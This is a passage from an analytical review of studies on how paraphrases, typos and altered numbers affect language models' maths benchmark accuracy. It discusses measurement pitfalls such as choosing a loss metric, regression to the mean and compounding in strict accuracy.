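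Padding each question with five quotation marks at the start lowered accuracy far more, and the drops followed no obvious order across models. Qwen3-8B lost more than twice as much as the smaller Qwen3-4B. But this padding is not a rewording in any useful sense, and a student is unlikely to type it.

*Brittlebench* has drawn attention for its result on rankings: a single change to the text altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This seems to contradict Lunardi and colleagues, whose rankings of 34 models hardly moved. The two findings are compatible, because any swap at all counts as a changed order. Romanou's team also measured how much the order changed, using Spearman's rank correlation:

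ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is how many places each one moves. With six models, a single swap between neighbours gives ρ = 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. When the prompt included worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave an average ρ of 0.95 to 0.96, which is less than one such swap per benchmark. Without worked examples, padding with quotation marks or blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67. One model falling three places would lower ρ to 0.66, and in a group of six, a loss like Qwen3-8B's could easily cause such a fall. The rankings are therefore unstable mainly where one or two models do much worse with odd formatting.

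A further claim in the paper is that robustness cannot be inferred from average accuracy. Romanou and colleagues base this on a brittleness score, the share of the variation in a model's results that comes from changes to the text. Suppose a model gets a particular question right in a share *q* of its versions, and gets a share *p* of all versions of all questions right. On a single benchmark, the score is

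brittleness = (average of *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The score is about half for most of the open-weight models and somewhat above a quarter for the closed ones.

This measure can make an accurate model look worse than it is. Take ten questions and two models, each of which wavers on exactly two of them, getting those right in half of the versions. The stronger model gets the other eight right every time. The weaker one always gets five right and three wrong. For both models the numerator is 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05. But the stronger model has *p* = 0.9 and a brittleness of 0.05/0.09, or 56%, while the weaker has *p* = 0.6 and a brittleness of 0.05/0.24, or 21%. They waver equally often, and the score calls the better model far more brittle. A similar brittleness score for two models with different accuracy therefore doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant. (Two Qwen3 models in *MathRobust-LV*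 also change places, depending on how one counts failures.)

GPT-5 is the clearest case here of a strong model that handles paraphrases badly. It had high accuracy on the original questions but lost 5.7 points when they were paraphrased, several times more than any open-weight model. Romanou's team ran this closed model with minimal reasoning and only once per question, so some of the loss may be random variation. The table also records the worst of three paraphrase types, which exaggerates the effect of chance. Still, the same procedure produced a loss of only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

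Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but not much more robust. They tested it on the word-level changes that did the most harm. Reasoning corrected about 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but the loss from noisy text fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38. Reasoning might be expected to help more, because a model that restates the problem before solving it depends less on the original phrasing. The researchers did not repeat the test with an open-weight model or with paraphrases.

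Typing errors separate accuracy from robustness more sharply. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two modes of the closed GPT-5.4 scored 90.8% and 90.5% on clean text but lost 9.3 and 14.7 points respectively to keyboard slips, with the larger loss in the mode that reasons before answering. In the paper's open-weight results on GSM8K, a slip in one word out of ten lowered Qwen3.5-9B from 84.5% to 70.6% and Gemma-2-9B from 80.4% to 72.9%, which reversed their ranking.

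The reversal involves maths questions and open-weight models, so it would matter a great deal if typing errors counted as rewordings. Zhu's team found that damaged numbers were the main source of failures on GSM8K. One of their changes swaps neighbouring characters, which could turn 12 into 21. Unless their script protected the digits, some of the models were answering a different question.

Ciphers and reversed text are even further from anything a user would write. Open-weight models that score well on competition maths can fail almost completely on text like this. Golsefid places the Robust Reasoning Benchmark in this category because it encodes or reverses the text, and at only one level of severity, whereas natural variation comes in degrees. A model has to decode such a question before it can start on the maths, so its failures may come from the decoding and don't show whether it would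 have handled an ordinary paraphrase.

An expert can also rewrite a problem to make a model fail. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), where AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad, includes a problem on which gpt-oss-120b's accuracy dropped from 70% to 20% after such edits. The edits keep the answer the same but exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions. The drop is large for a strong open-weight model, but this is one problem, chosen as an example, and a weaker model might have done worse.

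### Equal scores and unequal losses

Apart from GPT-5's trouble with paraphrases, the strongest counterexample comes from the English part of *MGSM-Pro*. Every model answered the same altered questions, so the example doesn't depend on a new measure of robustness or a comparison between different sets of changes. Xu and colleagues give these scores for open-weight models.

| Model | Original | New names only | New numbers only | Points lost to new numbers |
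|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 98.4% | 97.2% | 93.8% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 92.7% | 5.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.4% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.6% | 94.9% | 88.9% | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 94.4% | 81.6% | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.2% | 93.4% | 68.9% | 26.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.7% | 92.8% | 76.9% | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.3% | 80.5% | 56.0% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.1% | 84.7% | 87.7% | 1.4 |
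| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 68.1% | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.9% | 77.9% | 45.3% | 30.6 |

The two gpt-oss models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B scored within 1.2 points of each other on the original questions, a difference of three questions out of 248. When the numbers in the questions were changed, their scores ranged from 69% to 94%. Qwen3 32B scored 6 points below Llama 3 70B on the original questions but almost 19 points above it on the changed ones. With five versions of each question, these differences are too large to be due to chance.

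However, changing the numbers in a question does not reword it. When only the names were changed, the same four models lost between 0.2 and 1.8 points, so most of the spread disappeared. The table is therefore strong evidence that models with equal scores can lose very different amounts of accuracy when questions are altered, but only weak evidence that this happens when questions are reworded.

Gemma 2 27B had the only large loss from new names in the maths questions. Its accuracy fell by almost 10 points in English, while the less accurate Gemma 2 9B gained 2. This may not be a real counter-case, because the 27B model also lost nearly 17 points in French but gained 6 in Chinese, and it's hard to see why new names would have such opposite effects. A fault in how the script read the answers, or in some of the translated questions, seems at least as likely as a real effect of the names. Checking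 the failed answers would probably settle it.

Arithmetic errors help explain why changing the numbers in a question matters so much more than changing the names. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort two models' mistakes on the new-number questions into misreading, faulty logic and faulty arithmetic. Human annotators who checked its labels in Chinese and Yoruba agreed with over 90% of them. On the original questions, DeepSeek V3 had scored 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, 96.8%. On the new-number questions in English, the rate of arithmetic errors was 4.0% for DeepSeek and 14.8% for Gemini. Misreading was rare for both (1.2% and 0.8%), and faulty logic was about equally common in the two. Arithmetic errors therefore accounted for almost all of the gap that opened between the models, and rewording a question does not change its arithmetic.

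If Llama and Gemma failed for the same reason, their large losses reflect weak arithmetic that did not show with the original numbers. Some models may also have seen the original questions in training, which would raise their scores in the first column but not the others.

In this table, a model's losses are more closely related to who trained it than to its size or original score. The large losses are all in the Gemma family. All three Gemma 3 models lost 14 to 17 points when the numbers in the English questions changed, although the largest has nearly seven times as many parameters as the smallest and their original scores were 10 points apart. Both Gemma 2 models lost more than 30 points. The two Qwen models and the two gpt-oss models each lost less than 7.

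Xu and colleagues suggest that the training recipe is responsible, which is plausible but untested. Models in a family usually share training data and much of their design as well as a recipe, so comparing families can't separate the effects of these three factors. Extra reasoning may also help explain the difference, since the gpt-oss models always reason before they answer. It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 32B lost the least accuracy with its reasoning mode switched off.

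A model family can be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another. Gemma 2 9B lost 31 points when the numbers in the questions changed, one of the worst results in the table. But in the test by Zhu and colleagues, keyboard typos lowered its score only about half as much as Qwen3.5-9B's, even though a larger model in the Qwen family had done well when the numbers changed.

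## How the choice of failure measure changes the answer

Much of the evidence so far comes from tests that use different models, questions and alterations, which could explain some of the disagreement. *MathRobust-LV*, by Kirtane and colleagues, covers 29 open-weight models and changes only the wording of each problem. Even so, its results can support either answer, depending on how one counts failures.

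### The MathRobust-LV test

Kirtane and colleagues began with 130 fairly hard competition problems, half from MATH and half from Art of Problem Solving, a website that collects past competition questions. Every problem had to contain an unknown, such as *x*, and a real-world setting, so that the researchers could change both.

Two closed models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, received each problem with its answer and four examples of good rewordings. Each wrote two full rewrites of every problem, with a new letter for the unknown, giving 520 in all. The researchers checked the versions by hand and corrected some. (The book-trading problem described earlier suggests that this check missed some faults.)

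They chose this full rewrite over milder changes after a pilot in which 16 models attempted a single problem in several wordings. The best models did worse on the full rewrite than on any other wording. The main test therefore uses the kind of rewording that looked most damaging, based on one problem.

The researchers tested 34 models, five of them closed. A script read the final answer from a marked box, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers that were in the wrong format. The open-weight models could write at most about 14,000 tokens per answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training reasoning models, points out that a model scores zero if it runs out of tokens before giving its answer, however good its reasoning was.

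That limit may have been too low. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports results under a limit more than twice as high, 32,768 tokens. Fewer than 1% of answers ran out of tokens on MATH-500, but on AIME, a harder competition, four reasoning models ran out on 7% to 11% of attempts. Kirtane's team do not report how many answers their limit cut off. If a new wording makes a model reason for longer, some of its apparent loss of robustness comes from reaching the token limit.

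Of the 29 open-weight models, 24 lost accuracy on the reworded problems and five gained. The average loss was 2.6 percentage points. Kirtane and colleagues conclude that small models lose the most accuracy, 9 to 11 points, but only two of the five smallest had losses in that range.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Original | Reworded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.75 | 34.5% | 37.7% | +3.2 |
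| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 1.54 | 75.4% | 63.8% | −11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.78 | 58.4% | 48.9% | −9.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 1.78 | 59.1% | 55.8% | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.03 | 59.2% | 56.9% | −2.2 |

The last three models are about the same size and scored within a point of each other on the original problems, but one lost three to four times as much as the others when the problems were reworded. Only the wording changed here, whereas in most of the earlier examples of equal scores and unequal losses, the numbers in the questions had changed. Luck could explain part of the difference, though, because there were only 130 original problems.

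### Two models, four verdicts

Qwen3-32B has the highest clean accuracy of the open-weight models, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has one of the lower ones. Which of the two is more robust depends on the measure. Kirtane's team report only the scores and the points lost; the other figures can be calculated from the scores.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
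| Accuracy, original to reworded | 89.21% to 84.81% | 58.44% to 48.85% | |
| Points lost | 4.40 | 9.59 | Qwen3-32B |
| Share of accuracy lost | 4.9% | 16.4% | Qwen3-32B |
| Growth in errors | 41% | 23% | R1-Distill |
| Fall in the odds of a right answer | 32% | 32% | Tie |

Qwen3-32B's error rate rose from 10.79% on the original problems to 15.19% on the reworded ones, an increase of 4.40 points, or 41%. The smaller model's error rate rose from 41.56% to 51.15%, which is a larger increase in points (9.59) but a smaller relative increase (23%). The odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, fell by about a third for both models, from 8.3 to 5.6 for Qwen3-32B and from 1.41 to 0.96 for the smaller model.

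A simpler example shows why the measures disagree. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and another's falls from 20% to 10%. Both lose 10 points, but the first model's errors double, while the second loses half its right answers. Dividing the loss by the original accuracy therefore favors strong models, and dividing it by the original error rate favors weak ones. The odds of a right answer treat right and wrong answers symmetrically, and they fall by the same factor for both models.

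Qwen3-8B scored 77.62% on the original problems and 79.42% on the reworded ones, a gain of 1.80 points, while Qwen3-32B lost 4.40 points. Kirtane and colleagues name Qwen3-8B as the model that best combines robustness with accuracy on the new wordings. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the reworded problems was still 5.4 points higher, so a student would be better off using it.

Qwen3-8B's gain may be mostly due to bad luck on the original problems, where it scored below Qwen3-4B, which has half as many parameters. Its score on the reworded problems is about what one would expect for its size. On those problems, the six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B (leaving out the mixture-of-experts and "Thinking" versions) rank exactly in order of size, at 37.7%, 56.9%, 77.1%, 79.4%, 84.4% and 84.8%. The reworded scores are also less affected by chance because they rest on four times as many questions.

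### Correlations across the 29 models

Kirtane and colleagues do not report correlations, but anyone can calculate them from their table of scores. Across the 29 open-weight models, the correlation between clean accuracy and points lost is +0.44, so higher-scoring models tended to lose more points. This looks like evidence against treating accuracy as a sign of robustness.

The result depends on four models that scored below 50% on the original questions: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-4-mini-instruct, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4. All four scored higher on the reworded questions, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Rewording does not change a model's mathematical ability, so the gains must come from chance or clearer wording. Kirtane's team warn that a gain from a low starting score does not show robustness. Three of the four are general-purpose models without special training in long reasoning, while nearly all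 the rest of the 29 are reasoning models, so the correlation partly reflects a difference between two types of model.

Without those four, higher-scoring models lost slightly fewer points. The table gives the correlation between clean accuracy and each measure of loss. A positive number means higher-scoring models lost more.

| Measure of loss | All 29 models | The 25 above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | +0.44 | −0.14 |
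| Share of accuracy lost | +0.56 | −0.28 |
| Fall in the logarithm of the odds | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| Growth in errors | +0.52 | +0.31 |

Among the 25 models, higher scorers tend to be more robust by two measures and less robust by the other two, so a study that reported only one measure could support either conclusion. All four correlations are weak, and with so few models, correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction could easily arise by chance.

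Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on the reworded problems very well, with a correlation of +0.98 for all 29 models and +0.96 for the 25. The disagreement is only about the few points lost when the problems are reworded.

### Regression to the mean

Correlating a starting score with the change from it can also mislead because chance variation in the starting score affects both. Suppose two models would each get 80% right in the long run, however the questions are worded. By chance, one scores 84% on the original questions and the other 76%, and both score 80% on the rewordings. The first appears to have lost 4 points and the second to have gained 4, although rewording doesn't affect either model's accuracy.

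This is regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. It is more noticeable when measurement errors are larger, as *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains, and when researchers follow up only the cases selected by a first measurement.

The effect has misled medical researchers. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials of blood-pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial readings seemed to improve most. Researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for these patients, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

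Part of the trouble is that the starting score enters the calculation twice, once on its own and once, with a minus sign, in the change. Take two unrelated scores, *U*₁ and *U*₂, with the same variance *V*. The covariance of *U*₁ with *U*₂ − *U*₁ is −*V*, and the variance of *U*₂ − *U*₁ is 2*V*. Their correlation is therefore

−*V* / √(*V* × 2*V*) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

If scores were pure noise, a model's starting score would have a strong negative correlation with its change in score after rewording. Real models' scores on two wordings are closely related, so the effect is much smaller, but it still makes higher scorers look more fragile than they are.

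Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, give a formula for its size. Let *b* be the true slope, meaning how many points the change in score rises or falls for each extra point of true clean accuracy, and let *b*ₘ be the slope that researchers measure. Then

*b*ₘ − *b* = −(1 + *b*) × *δ*² / (*σ*² + *δ*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the models' true scores and *δ*² is the variance of the measurement error. The bias is large when the error is large compared with the real differences between models.

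This formula gives a rough limit for the *MathRobust-LV* results. The clean scores of the 29 models have a variance of about 320 squared points. If each answer were an independent coin toss weighted by the model's overall accuracy, the error variance would be about 14. That error could produce a slope of −0.04 even if rewording affected all models equally. The slope in the data is −0.08, meaning that models lose 0.8 more points for every additional 10 points of clean accuracy, so regression to the mean could account for about half of it.

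The 25 stronger models have scores closer together, with a variance of about 85, so the bias could be larger, up to −0.16. Their measured slope is +0.04. Correcting for the largest possible bias would raise it to about +0.24, so a model 10 points more accurate would lose 2.4 points less. The correction can only favour the higher scorers, but it is probably smaller than this, because a model gets many questions right or wrong every time, and treating its answers as coin tosses overstates the luck involved.

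An older remedy, from the statistician Oldham, compares the change with the average of the two scores instead of the first one. With this method, the correlation between accuracy and points lost is +0.36 for all 29 models and −0.29 for the 25. This reduces the bias but, as Chiolero and colleagues point out, the question becomes slightly different, because it is now about a score halfway between the two measurements.

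Fontanari and Santos advise against relying on such corrections. One popular method is itself biased, and another is unbiased in theory but gives erratic results in small samples. They recommend using the uncorrected slope and estimating how much the measurements vary when nothing has changed.

Repeating the first measurement is easier with open-weight models than with patients, because researchers only need to run the original questions again. They could sort the models by accuracy on the first run and calculate the loss on reworded questions from the second, so that a lucky first score would not create an apparent loss. If a model always picks its most probable next word, a second run would give identical answers, so the researchers would need a second ordinary wording of each question instead.

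### Flips that cancel out

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, because questions that a model newly gets right offset its flips.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how often this happens when about 10,000 tokens of made-up words are placed before a question. This adds a distraction rather than rewording the question, and the questions cover many subjects besides maths. They asked every question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, using ten different passages. This repetition makes the study useful here because it separates the effect on each question from random variation.

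They define instability as the average size of the change per question, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ*ₙ*|) / *n*

Here Δ*ᵢ* is the change in the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly. They also report the average drop in that chance across the tenth of questions where it fell most. Random sampling alone would push both numbers above zero, so they estimated its contribution and subtracted it. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test.

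| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change in points | Instability | Points lost on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 was perfectly robust by average score, but it lost nearly 20 points on a tenth of the questions and offset that loss with gains on others. Mistral-Large-3 scored only four points below DeepSeek-V4-Pro but lost about three times as much on its worst questions.

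Low accuracy can keep instability low. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-4.1 scored 3.8% and its instability was only 1.0. But instability can also rise when accuracy improves. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, accuracy rose slightly, from 72.5% to 73.8%, while instability rose from 3.7 to 6.3.

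A study with real paraphrases of maths problems supports the same warning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight and four closed models on four benchmarks, including 989 GSM8K problems. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks discarded any that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of a sample. The models always gave their most probable answer.

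The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. *Average accuracy* is the share of versions of each question that the model gets right. *Majority-vote accuracy* scores only the model's most common answer across all versions of a question, so one wrong answer among several right ones doesn't lower the score.

By average accuracy, Qwen3-8B lost more points than Qwen3-0.6B (6.3 versus 4.4), although its clean GSM8K score was higher (93.2% versus 62.7%). By majority vote, it lost fewer (1.7 versus 2.3). Qwen3-8B evidently failed on some versions of questions it could usually answer.

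The same reversal appears across all nine open-weight models. The correlation between clean accuracy and points lost, calculated from the published GSM8K scores, is +0.47 using average accuracy and −0.44 using majority vote. Without Qwen3-0.6B, by far the weakest of the nine, the first correlation falls to −0.17 and the second hardly changes. In both this study and *MathRobust-LV*, the finding that higher-scoring models lose more points depends on including the weakest models.

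Faghih and colleagues also counted how often the majority answer differed from the answer to the original wording. For GPT-3.5, an older closed model, the two differed on 12.7% of the GSM8K problems. Its majority-vote accuracy was still 1.5 points higher than its clean accuracy, so paraphrasing would seem to have helped if accuracy were the only measure.

The choice of measure does not always matter this much. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) mainly measures how consistent a model's answers are, but also calculates the spread of its scores and its relative loss of accuracy. The trends are similar with every measure. Measures are most likely to agree when models differ greatly in both accuracy and robustness. In *MathRobust-LV*, most losses are only a few points, so a different denominator is enough to change how the models rank.

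### Reliability near the ceiling

Strict accuracy can still separate models whose average scores are all close to 100%. The best evidence for this comes from closed models on mostly non-maths questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

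The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and all the versions in a group, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. The stricter measure widened the gap between the highest and lowest scores from about two points to about 12.

A model can fail a group because the question changed or because it gave a different answer to the same question, and these scores count both. The related versions are also not strict rewordings. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five test models had failed it at least once in four attempts, which selects questions on which models are unreliable. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to everyday reliability, but they do show how much a score of 97% can leave out.

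### Choosing a measure

For a tutoring service whose students each ask a question once, in their own words, the most useful measure is accuracy on reworded questions, regardless of how much accuracy dropped from the original wording. Qwen3-32B had a larger drop than Qwen3-8B but would still give more students the right answer. Accuracy on the original questions is also a good guide, since its correlation with reworded accuracy was +0.98 in *MathRobust-LV*.

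A teacher who gives every pupil a different version of the same problem has a stricter requirement, because even one wrong solution is unfair to the pupil who gets it. Strict accuracy fits this case if the test uses about as many versions as the class will, since adding versions can lower strict accuracy but never raise it. If the software rewrites each question several times and takes the most common answer, majority-vote accuracy is the better measure.

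Growth in errors matters to anyone who pays people to correct a model's mistakes. On the reworded questions in *MathRobust-LV*, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 4.4 points, which looks small but would mean 41% more corrections.

The accuracy drop is the right measure for checking whether a published score overstates how well a model handles other wordings. It is a poor way to rank models by robustness, especially if their original scores are far apart or come from a single run. Such a ranking requires the conditional flip rate, which is how often a model gets a reworded question wrong after answering the original correctly. It also requires knowing whether the questions each model originally got right were equally hard for each model.

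## How question difficulty confounds comparisons between models

If a weak model gets many questions right only by a narrow margin, its answers may flip more often than a strong model's, even when rewording affects both models equally.

On this view, clean accuracy still predicts how often a model will fail on reworded questions, because the questions are easier for strong models. We can therefore infer little from this relationship about how well any model handles unfamiliar phrasing.

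### A logistic model of rewording

Educational testing has a standard formula for question difficulty, the Rasch model. As *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) sets it out, the chance that someone with ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

*P* = e<sup>*θ* − *b*</sup> / (1 + e<sup>*θ* − *b*</sup>)

The chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. If this difference is 0, the chance is 50%, and if it is 3, the chance is about 95%.

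Suppose language models take the test, and rewording raises the difficulty of every question by 0.3 for every model. All the models are then equally sensitive to wording.

| Ability minus difficulty | Original wording | Reworded | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 95% | 93.4% | 1.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| −1.39 | 20% | 15.6% | 4.4 |

The model at 50% loses more than four times as many points as the model at 95%. For a small shift in difficulty, the loss is roughly the size of the shift multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original chance of success. This product is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. A model at 95% can still answer most questions when they become slightly harder, while a model at 20% already fails most of them and has few correct answers to lose.

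The odds of a right answer fall by 26% in all three rows, so comparing changes in odds is fairer than comparing changes in percentage points. In *MathRobust-LV*, the odds fell by 32% for both Qwen3-32B and the much weaker DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so by this measure the two models were equally sensitive to rewording. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a straight line relating 90 models' scores on MATH-500 to their scores on AIME 2025, both expressed as the logarithm of the odds, and tests whether one group of models scores higher than the line predicts. Researchers could do the same with scores on original and reworded questions.

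Even comparing odds can be misleading when they are calculated from accuracy on a whole benchmark. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, while another has a 95% chance on half of them and a 5% chance on the rest. Both score 50%. If rewording adds 0.3 to the difficulty of every question on the log-odds scale, the first model loses 7.4 points and the second only 1.4, because the second has no borderline questions. The second model's overall odds fall by about 6%, compared with 26% for the first, so it looks far more robust even though rewording made every question harder by the same amount for both.

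Questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the difference between ability and difficulty by a number called discrimination. One question has a discrimination of about 2.45. If its difficulty rose by 0.3, a model with a 50% chance of answering it correctly would fall to 32%. The same increase on a question with a discrimination of 1 would lower the chance from 50% to 42.6%.

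The Rasch model also assumes that a question is equally difficult for everyone, which is not quite true of language models. *RIDE* (2025) describes two maths questions that the same share of models, 37.14%, answered correctly. Four of the strongest models, including the open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved the first and failed the second, so some weaker models must have done the reverse. The share of models that solve a question is therefore a poor guide to how close a particular model is to failing it.

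### Compounding in strict accuracy

Strict accuracy, which requires a right answer in every wording, magnifies small differences between models. If a model has a chance *p* of getting each wording right, and its failures are independent, its strict accuracy over *k* wordings is *p<sup>k</sup>*. With six wordings, a model with a 96% chance on each has a strict accuracy of 78%, and a model with an 86% chance has 40%. The gap grows from 10 points to 38, even though both models' errors are random and neither model is sensitive to wording.

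*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested how much of the difference between real models comes from this compounding. It used theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics verified by the proof-checking program Lean, so the original statements are certainly true. GPT-4o restated each theorem in up to eight ways, such as by changing active voice to passive or swapping the sides of an inequality. The models had to answer TRUE or FALSE. GPT-4o itself accepted that every natural number divides zero but denied that zero has every natural number as a divisor.

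The main test has 50 theorems and 366 statements. Of the nine models, only DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B are open-weight. The table compares each model's strict accuracy with the figure expected from compounding, which is the model's accuracy raised to the sixth power because each theorem has about six rewordings, according to the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Strict accuracy predicted | Strict accuracy observed |
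|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (open) | 96.4% | 80% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.3% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 66% | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 93.0% | 65% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 90.5% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 40% | 50% |

Thomas and Thomas checked this more carefully with a permutation test. They shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across all the statements and recalculated its strict accuracy, repeating this 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps each model's number of errors the same but breaks any connection between errors and particular theorems. The shuffled answers produced a spread of 40.3 points between the best and worst models. The observed spread was 32.0 points, so compounding is more than enough to explain it.

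The models' strict accuracy was also about 9 points higher, on average, than in the shuffled data, and the difference was significant for six of the eight models in this part of the analysis. Their errors cluster, so a model that fails one wording of a theorem is unusually likely to fail another. Thomas and Thomas treat this clustering as the part of the result that arithmetic cannot explain. But differences in difficulty would also produce it, since a model that barely understands a theorem will probably fail several versions of it. Clustering also makes a model more consistent than chance would, so it is not a sign of sensitivity to wording.

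### Theorems that every model gets right

Thomas and Thomas propose a *Conditional Inconsistency Rate* to separate sensitivity from accuracy. Of the theorems that a model gets right in the original statement, it is the share for which the model gets at least one rewording wrong. The rate includes only rewordings that passed an audit for faults. The conditional flip rate instead looks at one original and one rewording at a time.

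All nine models got the same 43 original statements right. On these 43, DeepSeek V3 flipped on two theorems (4.7%) and Claude Haiku on 18 (41.9%). Across the nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy on the original statements and the inconsistency rate is −0.57, so the more accurate models tended to flip less. With so few models, the correlation would have to reach about −0.7 to be statistically significant.

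A larger set gave similar results, with rates of 9.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.7% for Haiku on 84 theorems that every model got right. The paper calls this set independent, but it includes the original 50 theorems.

This comparison may not fully control for difficulty, although Thomas and Thomas argue that it does so exactly because every model answered the same theorems correctly. A question that all the models get right can still be borderline for the weaker ones. A single right answer cannot distinguish a model that would succeed 99.5% of the time from one that would succeed 93% of the time.

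In the logistic model, if rewording makes the theorems harder by 0.3 for both of these language models, their chances of success on each rewording become 99.3% and 90.8%. Over six independent rewordings, the first has a 4% chance of failing at least once and the second a 44% chance. These figures are close to the rates for DeepSeek V3 and Haiku, even though rewording adds the same difficulty for both models in this example.

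The example also shows that compounding still affects Thomas and Thomas's rate. They say the rate is immune to it by design, but a theorem still has about six chances to flip, and one failure is enough to flip it.

### The repeated-sampling reply

A flip could also be a random error. Thomas and Thomas addressed this well by giving the models each statement eight times at a temperature of 0.7. They called a flip systematic if the model got the rewording right in at most two of the eight attempts.

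Most of the flips were systematic. Haiku flipped systematically on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, and flipped in any way on 37.5%. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest systematic rate, 4.0%. It is the only open-weight model with a full result, because DeepSeek R1 had no usable temperature setting and the paper gives no figure for Llama.

This rules out the simplest version of the calculation above, in which Haiku has a 91% chance of answering each rewording correctly. At that rate, it would almost never get the same rewording wrong six times out of eight. Its errors are reproducible, so particular wordings must be causing them.

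A thinner margin on the original question could still explain why Haiku fails on those wordings and DeepSeek doesn't. Some rewordings probably make a theorem much harder than others do. Suppose one of them adds 3.5 to the difficulty for every model. A model with a 99.3% chance of getting the original right would fall to 82% and usually pass, while one with an 88% chance would fall to 18%, which counts as a systematic flip. Repeating the original eight times might not reveal the thinner margin, because a model with an 88% chance gets all eight right more than a third of the time.

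A further experiment suggests that Haiku's margins are especially thin on true statements. Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each theorem, with a subtle error such as a missing condition, and reworded those as well. Haiku wrongly accepted at least one rewording of 14.6% of the false statements it had rejected in their original form. Its inconsistency rate on true theorems was 39.6%. Sonnet's rates were 6.7% on false statements and 12.8% on true ones, so the gaps between the models are 8 and 27 points. Perhaps Haiku tends to answer FALSE when a statement looks unfamiliar, which would cause more errors on true theorems and fewer on false ones. Thomas and Thomas conclude instead that rewording makes the model fail to recognise theorems it knows.

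The reply therefore shows that Haiku reliably flips its answers, but not whether it is more sensitive to wording or just less confident about the theorems. Researchers can separate these explanations in open-weight models, where they can read the probability that a model assigns to TRUE for the original statement. They can then compare models only on theorems for which this probability is about the same.

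### Harder theorems

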